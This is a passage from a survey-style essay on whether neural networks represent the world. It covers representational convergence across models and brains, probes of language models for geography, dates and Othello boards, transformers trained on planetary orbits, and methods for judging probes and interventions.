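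Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a pair's agreement and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when agreement was measured with linear CKA, but stayed near 0.85 when it was measured by the overlap of neighbours. The models didn't agree on distances, even to close neighbours. The researchers therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge only on which inputs are neighbours. For example, two models might both put wolves next to dogs and boats next to ships, but differ in how far they put the animals from the vessels.

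*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) organises such criteria for agreement in a lattice. On their account, the Platonic hypothesis is that agreement holds at the top of the lattice, but the evidence for it, the overlap of neighbours, is near the bottom.

Some of the agreement may have little to do with learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights are more alike than trained ones (CKA scores of 0.864 versus 0.612). Since an untrained model has learned nothing, its similarity to other models must come from their shared design and the inputs. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that the test data also contribute to the agreement. If half the test images show dogs and half show ships, almost any two competent models will probably agree on many neighbours.

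Even if the agreement between networks comes from learning, their states may not match the world. Two classifiers trained on photographs in which dogs and grass always appear together may have almost identical states, and both may call an empty lawn a dog. Landau and Keren argue that measures based on covariance can't solve this version of the disjunction problem, and that a stronger hypothesis would need to consider how networks use their states in a task. Agreement between vision and language models is better evidence, because a model trained only on text has received no images. But people choose both what to photograph and what to write about, so images and text can both reflect people's habits as well as facts about the world.

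### Comparisons with brains

Brains offer another test, since they developed under different constraints. Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, regards convergence as the default and reviews where it fails. He notes that researchers have matched the states of text and vision models without any paired examples, which suggests that the relations among the states are similar. But networks explain only about half of the variation in how neurons in high-level visual cortex respond, a figure that has hardly changed in ten years. Among image classifiers more than about 70 per cent accurate, the more accurate ones explain these neurons less well. Another study he cites found that with more training data, networks' behaviour keeps getting closer to people's, but the match with neurons levels off.

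Mineault also describes a 2026 study by Muzellec and Kar, who found it harder to predict a network's units from neurons than the reverse. This suggests that networks represent things that the brain doesn't. Brains and networks may still share a few dimensions along which their states vary a lot, so measures that give more weight to such dimensions can overstate the match.

An fMRI scanner measures blood flow, and each point in the scan combines the activity of roughly a million neurons over several seconds. Yet similar things, such as a robin and a sparrow, produce similar patterns in the scans. In *What the success of brain imaging implies about the neural code*, Guest and Love infer from this that at least part of the brain's code must be *functionally smooth*, which means that similar inputs lead to similar states.

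Many useful codes aren't smooth. A hash function, which computers use to store and find data, gives similar inputs unrelated codes. Guest and Love's other example encodes three yes-or-no features as 1 or −1, along with a constant and all the products of the features. The eight states are all equally far apart, so the similarity matrix contains no structure, though a linear probe could read each feature perfectly. If the brain used only such codes, its pattern for a robin would be no closer to its pattern for a sparrow than to its pattern for a car.

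The inference is sound for brain areas where imaging has revealed such similarities. It doesn't cover areas where imaging fails, because the scanner couldn't detect a code that isn't smooth. Smoothness also isn't evidence of learning. In Guest and Love's networks with random weights, the correlation between the similarity of inputs and the similarity of states was 0.86 after one layer and fell to 0.22 after eight. Untrained language models may resemble one another partly because each preserves some of the similarities already present in the text.

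Guest and Love also examined a trained classifier whose top five guesses include the correct label about 95 per cent of the time. In a middle layer, its states for lions were more like those for robins than those for guitars. In a late layer, tigers still resembled other tigers, but mopeds were no more like sports cars than like robins. The network could name all of them without preserving the similarity between kinds of vehicle, because its training rewarded only the correct label. Training on a task such as guessing how an unfamiliar vehicle moves would more strongly favour similar states for mopeds and sports cars.

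## Whether the structure inside language models is that of the world or of text

Unlike an image classifier, which receives pictures of dogs, a language model trained only on text receives only words. If relations among its states match relations in the world, the match must come from how people write about the world. The model might depend on that match, or only on patterns in the text that happen to have the same structure.

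### Colours, places and a board game

Much of the debate goes back to experiments from 2021 to 2023. Abdou and colleagues (2021) gave three language models prompts that mentioned colours such as violet, turquoise and olive. They compared the resulting activation vectors with the colours' positions in CIELAB, a three-dimensional coordinate system for colour, and found that similar colours tended to produce similar vectors. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams describes the match as modest but statistically significant.

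In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained linear probes on the states of existing models, including Llama-2, to predict the coordinates of places and the years in which historical figures died. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) reports that, for names outside their training data, the Llama-2 probes explained 88 to 91 per cent of the variation in coordinates and 79 to 84 per cent of the variation in year of death. Gurnee and Tegmark called such representations "the basic ingredients of a world model".

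Kenneth Li's team (2022) trained a model only on lists of moves in Othello, a game in which players capture each other's pieces on a board of 64 squares. The model never received the rules or a picture of the board. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* reports that it still learned to favour legal moves, and that probes could predict from its internal states whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

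A sufficiently powerful probe might have computed the board from a list of moves encoded in the states. The team therefore edited the states to encode a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed as expected for the new board. This is much better evidence than the probe results alone that the model used something like a board. Editing a single layer had some effect, but editing several worked better, probably because later layers could otherwise recover the original game from unedited states.

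### What word statistics already contain

Barenholtz repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's analysis without a language model. One version used GloVe, which gives each word a fixed vector based on the words that appear near it. This version averaged the vectors of the words in each name. Another used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate fixed vector for each Wikipedia article, so places with the same name get different vectors.

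| Source of the vectors | Variation in latitude / longitude explained | Median error | Variation in year of death explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 48% / 55% | 3,480 km | 54% |
| Wikipedia2Vec, articles | 79% / 79% | 2,448 km | 80% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 77% / 81% | 1,192 km | 74% |
| Llama-2-7B | 89% / 90% | 758 km | 82% |

Llama-2 does best, but fixed vectors reach most of its score. The vectors have an advantage because each one is already matched to the right place or person, and because they come from Wikipedia, as does the test data.

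A high score also doesn't require anything like a map. Guessing that every place is at the average position of the places in its country explains 96 to 97 per cent of the variation, more than any of the models do. Word associations are a good guide to a place's country or region. In GloVe, names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "organising", and names of western places are closer to words connected with American universities. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the probes' training, every set of vectors located that continent's places less accurately than a constant guess would have.

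However, Llama-2 has some local geography that the fixed vectors don't explain. Barenholtz removed everything in the model's states that a linear map could predict from a place's country, then trained a new probe on what was left. Within countries, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.55 with latitude and 0.53 with longitude. These correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39 after Barenholtz also removed what the states shared with the fixed vectors. The remaining geography could still come from subtler associations among words.

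The same check is useful for claims about emotions. Barenholtz used averaged word vectors to guess which of 12 emotions a character felt in stories that never named the emotion. The guesses were right 41 to 51 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for random guessing.

Word statistics contain so much structure partly because of a symmetry in how people write, as Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. Word-embedding models learn vectors whose inner products approximate a score for each pair of words. It is roughly the score from Huh and colleagues' idealised world, which depends on how much more often two things appear together than they would by chance. Suppose that the score for two seasons depends only on how far apart they are in the year. It is 2 for a season with itself, 1 for neighbouring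 seasons and 0 for opposite ones. These vectors reproduce every score exactly:

| Season | Vector |
|---|---|
| Spring | (1, 1, 0) |
| Summer | (1, 0, 1) |
| Autumn | (1, −1, 0) |
| Winter | (1, 0, −1) |

The first number is always the same, and the other two put the seasons in order around a circle. Any other vectors with these inner products would form the same shape, perhaps rotated or reflected.

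Karkada and colleagues prove that, in word-embedding models, the vectors for the months form a closed loop if how often two months appear together depends only on the time between them. The vectors for years form an open curve, and a linear probe can read the date from it. Word vectors trained on Wikipedia fit these predictions well, and so do the internal states of large language models, although the proofs don't cover large language models.

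The researchers then deleted every co-occurrence of two months from the Wikipedia statistics, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. They attribute this to the effect of the time of year on many other words. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" more often near "August", so each month's place in the year can be recovered from how often it appears near seasonal words. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) makes a similar case for hierarchies of concepts, while *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) investigates when such geometry arises without relying on co-occurrence.

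The circular arrangement of months inside language models comes from statistics of text, but those statistics have that shape because events such as snow are seasonal. The usual associations in text still don't hold everywhere. December is a summer month in Sydney, so a model that relied only on the usual associations of "December" would get the season there wrong.

### The octopus and the telegraph

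Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means. They imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts in and answers one of the islanders itself. Its replies about coconuts may sound sensible, but it has never encountered a coconut and has no way to connect the signal for "coconut" with the fruit.

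Some philosophers answer that relations among the octopus's internal states could mirror relations among things on the islands. Iwan Williams thinks this is too hasty, because such a match might play no role in what the system does. It could be a coincidence, as it would be if distances among states of a frog's brain matched distances among asteroids. It could also be a by-product of a match with text. A language model might rely only on which words people use near "turquoise" and "navy", and relations among its states would then mirror relations among the colours because people's use of colour words mirrors them.

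Williams therefore asks whether later processing responds to the relations among the states, and whether the model succeeds because those relations match the world. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) provide some evidence on the first question. They found that when a model answers "Warsaw" to a question about Poland's capital, some of its layers add a particular vector to its state. Adding the same vector when the model was about to say "China" tended to push it towards "Beijing", though this had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. So the models use a relation between countries and capitals, but it could be a relation between words that people often write together.

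The second point depends on what counts as success. Suppose that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. "Warsaw" is then a failure if the model's task is to name the capital, but still a success if its task is to predict what people write. A match with the world can explain success only if getting the world wrong would make the system fail. Fine-tuning that rewards true answers can create such a task. A robot that has to find a sponge and wipe up a spilled drink is a clearer case, because it will fail if it relies on what people usually write about sponges and the sponge is somewhere else.

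Williams accepts that a model trained only to predict text could use the world's structure to do so. To continue an essay by someone who is bad at geography, it might first compute the right answer and then adjust it. He proposes changing the model's states to match either the real relations or the relations in text more closely, and seeing which change helps more. Australia and Nigeria are good test cases because Sydney and Lagos probably appear with their countries' names more often than the capitals do.

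Chen and colleagues (2023) came close to this experiment. They pushed the states for city names away from the position that a probe associated with the city's true coordinates, and the models became much worse at naming the city's country. Pushing the states closer helped slightly. But they didn't try the same thing with relations in text. We would also expect this result under either hypothesis, because a push along the latitude direction probably makes a city's state more like those of cities in other countries, including their word associations.

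### A definition with conditions against trivial cases

People often say that such experiments reveal a "world model" without agreeing on what that is. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a definition. Let $w$ be a state of the world, $\alpha$ the process that turns it into the network's input, and $f_1$ the part of the network that turns the input into an internal state. The internal state contains a world model if

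$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w)$$

where $\varphi$ gives a simplified description of the world and $g$ reads that description from the internal state. Both functions have to be simple. Otherwise every network would qualify, since we could choose any $g$ and define $\varphi$ as whatever it produced. In practice, the two sides need to be only approximately equal.

For the Othello network, $w$ is the game, $\alpha(w)$ is the list of moves, and $\varphi(w)$ is the contents of the 64 squares. The network meets most of the further conditions.

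| Condition | What it requires | Does the Othello network meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | No equally simple function gets the description from the input | Yes. Who holds a square depends on how the moves interact |
| Emergent | No equally simple function gets it from the output | Probably. Different boards can allow the same moves |
| Causal | The description determines some aspect of the output | Largely. Editing the board changes the predicted moves |
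| Complete | The description determines the whole output | No. The network also relies on brittle rules of thumb |

Li and colleagues are less sure about Gurnee and Tegmark's places and dates. They point out that word co-occurrences already contain a rough linear model of geography, so a language model may not have had to learn one in their sense. Barenholtz's results suggest this worry is largely justified. For general-purpose models, Li and colleagues expect at best a *local* world model, which works only for some kinds of input.

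Othello is a good example of a network going beyond word associations, but it can't show whether the network's structure is that of the world or of the text. The moves completely determine the board, so anything true of the board follows from what the network has read. With Warsaw and Kraków, however, the facts can change while the text stays the same.

### Whether models apply the structure to new tasks

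A system that has learned how its world works should be able to apply that knowledge to new problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this with a transformer trained on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in new orbits.

They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the two bodies and $r$ is the distance between them. The transformer's predictions were poor. When the researchers had a program search for formulas that fitted its predictions, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was

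$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$$

which doesn't even mention distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law.

Vafa and colleagues also trained Othello networks on many small artificial tasks in which the correct answer depended only on the board. A network that generalises by board should give the same answer whenever two games reach the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer that had first learned Othello scored 0.70, and one that hadn't scored 0.71. They trained another network to reconstruct the board, and its reconstructions were often wrong but still had the same legal moves as the real board.

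The researchers suggest that these networks tend to group situations by what can come next. In a simpler task, a marker moves left or right along a line of five positions. It can't move left from position 1 or right from position 5, but every move is legal from positions 2, 3 and 4, so a network predicting the next legal move could treat those three alike. This structure comes from the task rather than from the world as a whole or from word statistics.

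The Othello results don't contradict the earlier editing experiments. The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that two games that reach the same board by different moves almost surely produce different states. After a small amount of new training, the network can come to rely on those differences even if its states also encode the board. The low score is therefore evidence of what the network generalises from most easily, not that its states lack the board.

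There is also a more mundane explanation for the failure with planets. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Kepler to Newton* that Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. At the start of training, the model represented neighbouring bins no more similarly than distant ones. Even after training, a linear probe explained only about 86 per cent of the variation in the true coordinates, and forces are hard to calculate from such imprecise distances.

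Liu and colleagues instead gave their transformers continuous coordinates and added noise to the earlier positions during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. What the networks learned then depended on how many earlier positions they could use.

| Positions available | Variation in force explained by a probe | Variation in the shape of the ellipse explained by a probe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
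| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

With two positions, the network seemed to calculate forces, as Newton did. With 100, it seemed to fit an ellipse to the orbit, as Kepler did, and its predictions were more accurate.

The result with two positions is less surprising than it looks. For a planet of unit mass and a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + F\,\Delta t^2$$

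so a network that predicts it accurately from the last two positions can hardly avoid calculating the force. The task almost dictates the answer, which is what the "emergent" condition is meant to exclude. Still, the comparison is instructive. Forces and ellipses are both real features of planetary motion, so even when a network's states do match the world, the task can decide which part of the world they match.

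### Symbols inside the states

The best evidence that a large language model uses structure among its states concerns the structure of its prompt. If a network simply added up vectors for the words in "cats chase dogs", it would get the same result for "dogs chase cats". McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether networks avoid this by combining each word with its position. If $f_i$ is a vector for word $i$ and $r_i$ is a vector for its role, such as subject or object, their hypothesis is that the state is approximately

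$$W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other. The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ then rearrange the result.

The researchers fitted this formula to the states of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, as it worked on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and grammar. They then replaced the model's states for the varying part of the prompt, at every layer, with the formula's output. With the best choice of roles, average accuracy on every task stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's. The formula also let them edit one part of a state at a time. After the model read "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they could make it respond as though the economists were the polite ones. Changing the 3 to an 8 in its state for −2 + 3 × −4 changed its answer from −14 to −34. Across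 31 types of edit, the edits worked as intended about 90 per cent of the time.

McCoy and colleagues also tested whether the formula was just storing a separate code for each pairing of word and position. For smaller networks and seven language models, they fitted the formula with some pairings left out, and it generally still predicted the states for those pairings much better than chance.

This satisfies Iwan Williams's first requirement, since later processing clearly responds to the structure. But the structure is that of the sentence, because the model would encode "the polite economists" the same way even if the economists were rude. The distinction between text and world hardly matters in arithmetic and code, where the text contains everything the task is about. The roles that worked best also varied with the task. For code, one role was being the second letter in the list assigned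 to $x$, which doesn't help turn an active sentence into a passive one.

### Experiments that could separate world, text and task

The hypotheses make different predictions in the unusual cases where the structure of text differs from that of the world. French Guiana, for example, is in South America but is part of France and uses the euro.

| Experiment | If states follow the world | If they follow word statistics | If they follow the task |
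|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for the location of French Guiana | Near Brazil | Pulled towards France | Accurate only if training made location matter |
| Edit states to fit either real relations or co-occurrences | Fitting real relations helps more | Fitting co-occurrences helps more | Only edits to distinctions the task needs matter |
| Keep the data but change the training task | Structure stays much the same | Structure stays much the same | Structure changes |

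Only the last row has had a fairly direct test so far, and the results with planets suggest that the internal structure reflects the task. It is unclear how far this extends to large language models, whose training text covers so many subjects that predicting it amounts to many tasks at once.

A cleaner experiment would train a model on a large body of text about an invented country. The text would state the distances between towns, but the towns mentioned together most often would be far apart. Researchers could then probe the model's internal states for the towns' positions and ask it for routes that no sentence describes. If the positions found matched the stated distances, and distorting them in the model made its routes worse, word co-occurrence couldn't explain the model's success. The model would still have learned its map from text, but from the content of the sentences.

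## Whether a successful probe shows that a network represents something

A researcher who wants to know whether a language model places French Guiana near Brazil or near France usually fits a probe to read a location from the thousands of numbers in the model's internal state. If the probe finds the right location, the numbers contain information about where the place is. That doesn't show that the network represents the place, because the score also depends on the probe and the test examples, and the network may never use the information the probe reads.

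### How to fit a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether one layer of a language model distinguishes nouns from verbs. The researcher runs thousands of sentences through the model, without changing its weights, and saves the layer's activation vector for every noun and verb. Linguists have labeled the nouns and verbs in the same sentences. "Love" is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "they love music", so the right label depends on the sentence as well as the word.

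The usual probe is a linear classifier. It multiplies the activation vector $h$ by a list of weights $w$, adds a constant $b$, and turns the total into a probability:

$$p(\text{noun}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

With weights $w = (1.5, -1)$ and a constant $b = -1$, the vector (2, 1) gives a total of 1, which makes the probability of "noun" 73 per cent. The probe's loss on a word is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct label, so the loss here is 0.45 bits if the word is a noun and 1.89 bits if it is a verb. Fitting the probe means adjusting $w$ and $b$ to lower the average loss.

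The researcher then tests the probe on new sentences and compares its score with baselines. If 90 per cent of the test words are nouns, a probe that always answers "noun" is right 90 per cent of the time. Another baseline is a probe fitted to the model's input embeddings, which identify each word but contain no information about its sentence. A third is a probe fitted to the same model with random weights.

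Testing a probe on new examples is a weak test if they are too much like the ones it was trained on. Yetman discusses probes that Levinstein and Herrmann fitted to the states of the language model LLaMA to separate true statements from false ones. The probes were 72 to 97 per cent accurate on six sets of statements, but their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the same statements, in some cases to below chance. A probe that had only learned which words usually go together would fail in this way, because it would call both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" true.

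### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe is itself a small learning system, so it may have learned the task from the labels and be using the network's states only to identify each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with a control task in which every word in the vocabulary has a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. "Cat" might always be labelled 7, for example. Since these labels have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's label. The *selectivity* of a probe is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

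Hewitt and Liang tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, with 45 grammatical labels.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do about equally well on the real labels. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units can learn almost any labelling of the vocabulary, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is little evidence of how ELMo organises grammar. In a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, a similar probe did slightly better on the random version than on the real one. Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 versus 96.6 per cent), but more selective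 on the second (31.4 versus 26.0), perhaps because the word is easier to identify from the first layer.

A control has to rule out the particular shortcut that the data offer a probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning into another run will recover the answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, on average by 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probes must therefore have detected some difference between successful and failed states other than position.

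High selectivity is weaker evidence that a network's states encode the probed property than Barez and colleagues take it to be. Testing a probe on random labels measures how well it can memorise words, but a truth probe that had learned which words go together could be highly selective and still fail on negations.

Low selectivity isn't decisive either. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48 per cent on random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones, but another test in the paper suggested that the probe wasn't learning the task by itself. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe. The network's states identify each word, and a probe can't learn the control task without that information.

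### Why an unrestricted probe proves so little

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should stop worrying about powerful probes. If the aim is to measure how much information a state $R$ carries about a label $T$, they should always use the best probe they can find. The information is the uncertainty about the label, $H(T)$, minus the uncertainty that remains once we know the state. A probe's average loss $L$ can't be lower than that remaining uncertainty, so

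$$I(T;R)\;\ge\;H(T)-L$$

If nouns and verbs are equally common, the label's entropy $H(T)$ is 1 bit. A probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits therefore shows that the states carry at least 0.8 bits about the label, and a probe with a lower loss would raise this bound. Pimentel and colleagues see no difference between a probe that learns the task and one that extracts linguistic structure from the states.

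Processing can't add information, and a model with a different state for every sentence loses none, so its states carry exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences do. A probe without limits could work out the sentence from the states and then parse it. Its perfect score would be evidence about English grammar, and it would get the same score on a network with random weights.

Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues suggest that a probe can get much of its information from the words alone. The researchers compared the states of BERT, an early language model, with fixed vectors that identify each word but ignore its context. BERT's states provided more information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. They provided more about grammatical relations between words in every language, but never by more than 12 per cent.

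The argument is sound, but Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, reply that this is the wrong kind of information to measure. An encrypted document carries as much information about its topic as the readable version, since anyone with unlimited time could decrypt it, but we would still say that decrypting it was useful. A language model may likewise put information about grammar into a form that is easier to use, and a measure that ignores the effort of decoding can't detect that.

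Limiting the number of examples used to train a probe can help to distinguish trained networks from random ones, as Zhang and Bowman found. Hewitt and Liang cite this result and point out that a general rule should take fewer examples to learn than a long list of arbitrary labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) scores a probe by the number of bits needed to transmit the labels together with the probe. A probe that has memorised the vocabulary takes many bits to describe, which worsens its score even if it is accurate.

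### Conditional probing

Subtracting a baseline's score can go wrong when the baseline and the state contain different information. Suppose there are 100 words, half of them nouns and half verbs. The word alone determines the label for 90 of them, and the other 10 are ambiguous words like "love". Suppose also that a layer keeps only the labels of the ambiguous words.

| What the probe receives | Correct labels |
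|---|---|
| The word only | 95 (90, plus half of the ambiguous ones by guessing) |
| The layer's state only | 55 (10, plus half of the others by guessing) |
| Both | 100 |

The ordinary comparison subtracts 95 from 55 and gives the layer a score of −40, although the layer has solved the only hard part of the problem. Conditional probing gives the word to both probes and the state to only one. The score is 100 − 95 = 5, which is what the state contributes beyond the word.

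Hewitt and colleagues used conditional probing to answer the question about ELMo's layers. The first layer provides 0.22 bits of information about parts of speech beyond what the input embeddings provide, and the second provides 0.20, so the layers are closer than the ordinary comparison suggested (0.20 versus 0.16). In RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, information about parts of speech had seemed to fade in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that the information that fades is mostly what was already available from the word, while information derived from context persists into much deeper layers.

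The method corrects only for the baselines that researchers think to include. For example, conditioning on the word would not have revealed the flaw in the truth probes that failed on negations.

### Why linear probes need a defence

Most researchers limit their probes by making them linear. Hewitt and colleagues treat this choice as a hypothesis about the form in which a network stores a property, and decline to say which form is correct.

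The best defence of using only linear probes is that a single unit in the next layer could easily compute whatever they find, since it also starts by taking a weighted sum of the state. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, argues that we use probes as stand-ins for later layers because we can't observe how those layers decode a state, so a probe they couldn't imitate is a poor stand-in. Harding suggests choosing probes that are linear and as small as possible, but regards both as rules that evidence about a particular network could overturn.

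A network could easily use information that a linear probe misses. Suppose a state contains two numbers, each 1 or −1, and the property of interest is whether they differ. No linear probe can classify more than three of the four possible cases correctly, but the next layer can compute the answer with two ordinary units. Yetman therefore considers a probe's failure poor evidence that the information is absent, and recommends trying several kinds of probe. Even when a linear probe succeeds, it shows only that the network could read the property.

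### Changing the state

To find out whether a network uses a property, researchers change the state and observe what the network does. If $u$ is a vector of length 1 that points in the direction the probe reads, they can erase the property by removing that component of the state, or shift it by adding some multiple of $u$:

$$h_{\text{erased}}=h-(u\cdot h)\,u \qquad\qquad h_{\text{shifted}}=h+\alpha u$$

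With $u=(1,0)$ and $h=(3,4)$, erasing gives $(0,4)$. Shifting by −6 along $u$ gives $(-3,4)$, which reverses the probe's reading. A third method, patching, copies part of the state from a run on a different input, so the new value is one the network produces on its own.

An edit to a network's internal state should change its behaviour in the way the supposed content predicts. Harding describes a model that continues "The man with the children". Before the edit, it gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If the edit erases whether the subject is singular or plural, the two should become about equally likely. If the model instead switches to 99 per cent "was" and 1 per cent "were", its prediction may be worse, but the edit has evidently changed the tense and left the number alone. The Othello edits passed a demanding version of this test, because the moves the model predicted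 afterwards suited the edited board.

An edit can fail to change behaviour even though the network uses the property. Suppose a state stores the subject's grammatical number in two separate units, and the probe reads the first while the network reads the second. Erasing the first will not change behaviour. Harding therefore requires an erasing edit to make every plausible probe less certain, which in practice means fitting many probes.

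Researchers can also make the opposite mistake, because an edit can change behaviour by altering something other than the property it targets. In Harding's example, an edit to the subject's number might disrupt the model's analysis of the whole sentence. Researchers can test for this by checking that probes for other properties still give the same results. But they can only check properties they have already thought of and found, and a network may depend on others that nobody has named.

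Strong edits can also hide the normal cause of a behaviour. Suppose a network writes a plural verb whenever $a+b$ is greater than zero. In ordinary use $a$ stays between −1 and 1 while $b$ is either −5 or 5, so $b$ alone decides the verb. A researcher who has found only $a$ adds 10 to it, and the verb becomes plural every time. The experiment shows that $a$ can control the verb, but wrongly suggests that it normally does. Patching in values of $a$ from other sentences would have shown that its ordinary variation makes no difference. Harding also mentions comparing an edit with random edits of similar size, which would help detect effects that come merely from disturbing the network.

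### Matching any network to any algorithm

Some researchers use interventions to test a hypothesis about the whole procedure a network follows. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) consider sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". One possible algorithm records whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name.

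To test whether a network follows this algorithm, the researchers look for the part of its state that holds the recorded fact. They transform the state with an invertible function, called an alignment map, and replace some of the resulting numbers with those from a sentence in which the first person is the giver. Then they undo the transformation and let the network continue. If the network follows the algorithm, it should now answer "Kristi". The proportion of replacements that have the predicted result measures how closely the network matches the algorithm.

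The researchers find the alignment map by training it, so the result depends on which maps they allow. Sutter and colleagues prove that if any map is allowed, a network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm that solves it. They assume that the set of possible inputs is countable, that every input produces a different state in each layer, and that each layer has at least one state leading to each answer. The steps of the algorithm must also fit the order of the network's layers. Since every input has its own state, a flexible enough map can distinguish each pair of inputs the researcher combines and send the mixture to a state that leads to the required answer. Newman's objection to structural resemblance relied on a similar freedom to choose the relation after the fact.

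Sutter and colleagues also found this problem in practice when they trained alignment maps for language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest models could do the task with Juana and Kristi, but the maps gave a perfect match at every size even when the models' weights were random. In the largest model, a complex map gave a nearly perfect match from the start of training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. A linear map's match improved roughly as the model got better at the task.

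That last result is some reason to trust linear maps, although the researchers admit they can't support this intuition with an argument, and linear maps sometimes did better than the model itself. Testing on new data is a better safeguard. The complex map failed when the test sentences contained names that had not occurred in training. It had apparently memorised facts about particular names, much as a probe can memorise labels for particular words. A match is much harder to dismiss if it holds for new names and the same kind of map can't achieve it on an untrained network.

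### Three standards

Harding, Yetman, and the neuroscientists and philosophers led by Pohl have each proposed conditions that say when a state represents something.

On Harding's account, a network represents a property only if its states carry information about the property, the network uses that information for a task, and its states can misrepresent the property. To test the last condition, a researcher finds an input on which the network fails, edits the state so that it represents the property correctly, and checks whether the output improves. For example, a model might classify "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, editing the state to represent "waltzes" as a noun should make the model classify the sentence as grammatical.

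Yetman offers four conditions that are together sufficient for representation, without insisting that all four are necessary. They are that the state carries information about a feature, that the system can exploit that information, that exploiting it enables behaviour that concerns the feature and is robust to small changes in circumstances, and that the state plays a causal role in the mechanism producing this behaviour. Someone who uses a map of Toronto only to soak up spilled milk, for example, isn't exploiting its information about the streets.

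Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, describe four dimensions along which evidence can vary, and don't set a threshold. If $s$ is the feature of interest, $n$ stands for other features and $r$ is the neural response, three of the dimensions are

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{I(s;r)}{H(s)} \qquad \text{specificity}=\frac{I(s;r)}{H(r)} \qquad \text{invariance}=1-\frac{I(n;r\mid s)}{H(r\mid s)}$$

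Sensitivity is high when the response reveals the feature, and specificity is high when little besides the feature changes the response. Invariance is high when other features make little difference while the feature is held fixed. The fourth dimension, functionality, is whether the rest of the brain uses the response as information about the feature. If activity merely spills over into a neighbouring area, that area could be sensitive without being functional.

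One example is a search for brain activity that represents whether an apple is ripe. If all the ripe apples in the experiment are red and all the others are green, neurons that respond only to colour will have a sensitivity to ripeness of 1. If colour and ripeness vary independently, the neurons' sensitivity to ripeness and invariance to colour both drop to 0. The same neurons can therefore pass or fail the test for representing ripeness, depending on which apples the experiment uses.

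| Question | Information, use, misrepresentation | Information, exploitability, behaviour, role | Sensitivity, specificity, invariance, functionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does it rule out rival properties? | Edits must leave them unchanged | The behaviour must concern the feature | Vary them and measure invariance |
| Is the verdict tied to one task? | Yes | No | No |
| Must error be possible? | Yes | No | Not listed, though errors lower sensitivity |
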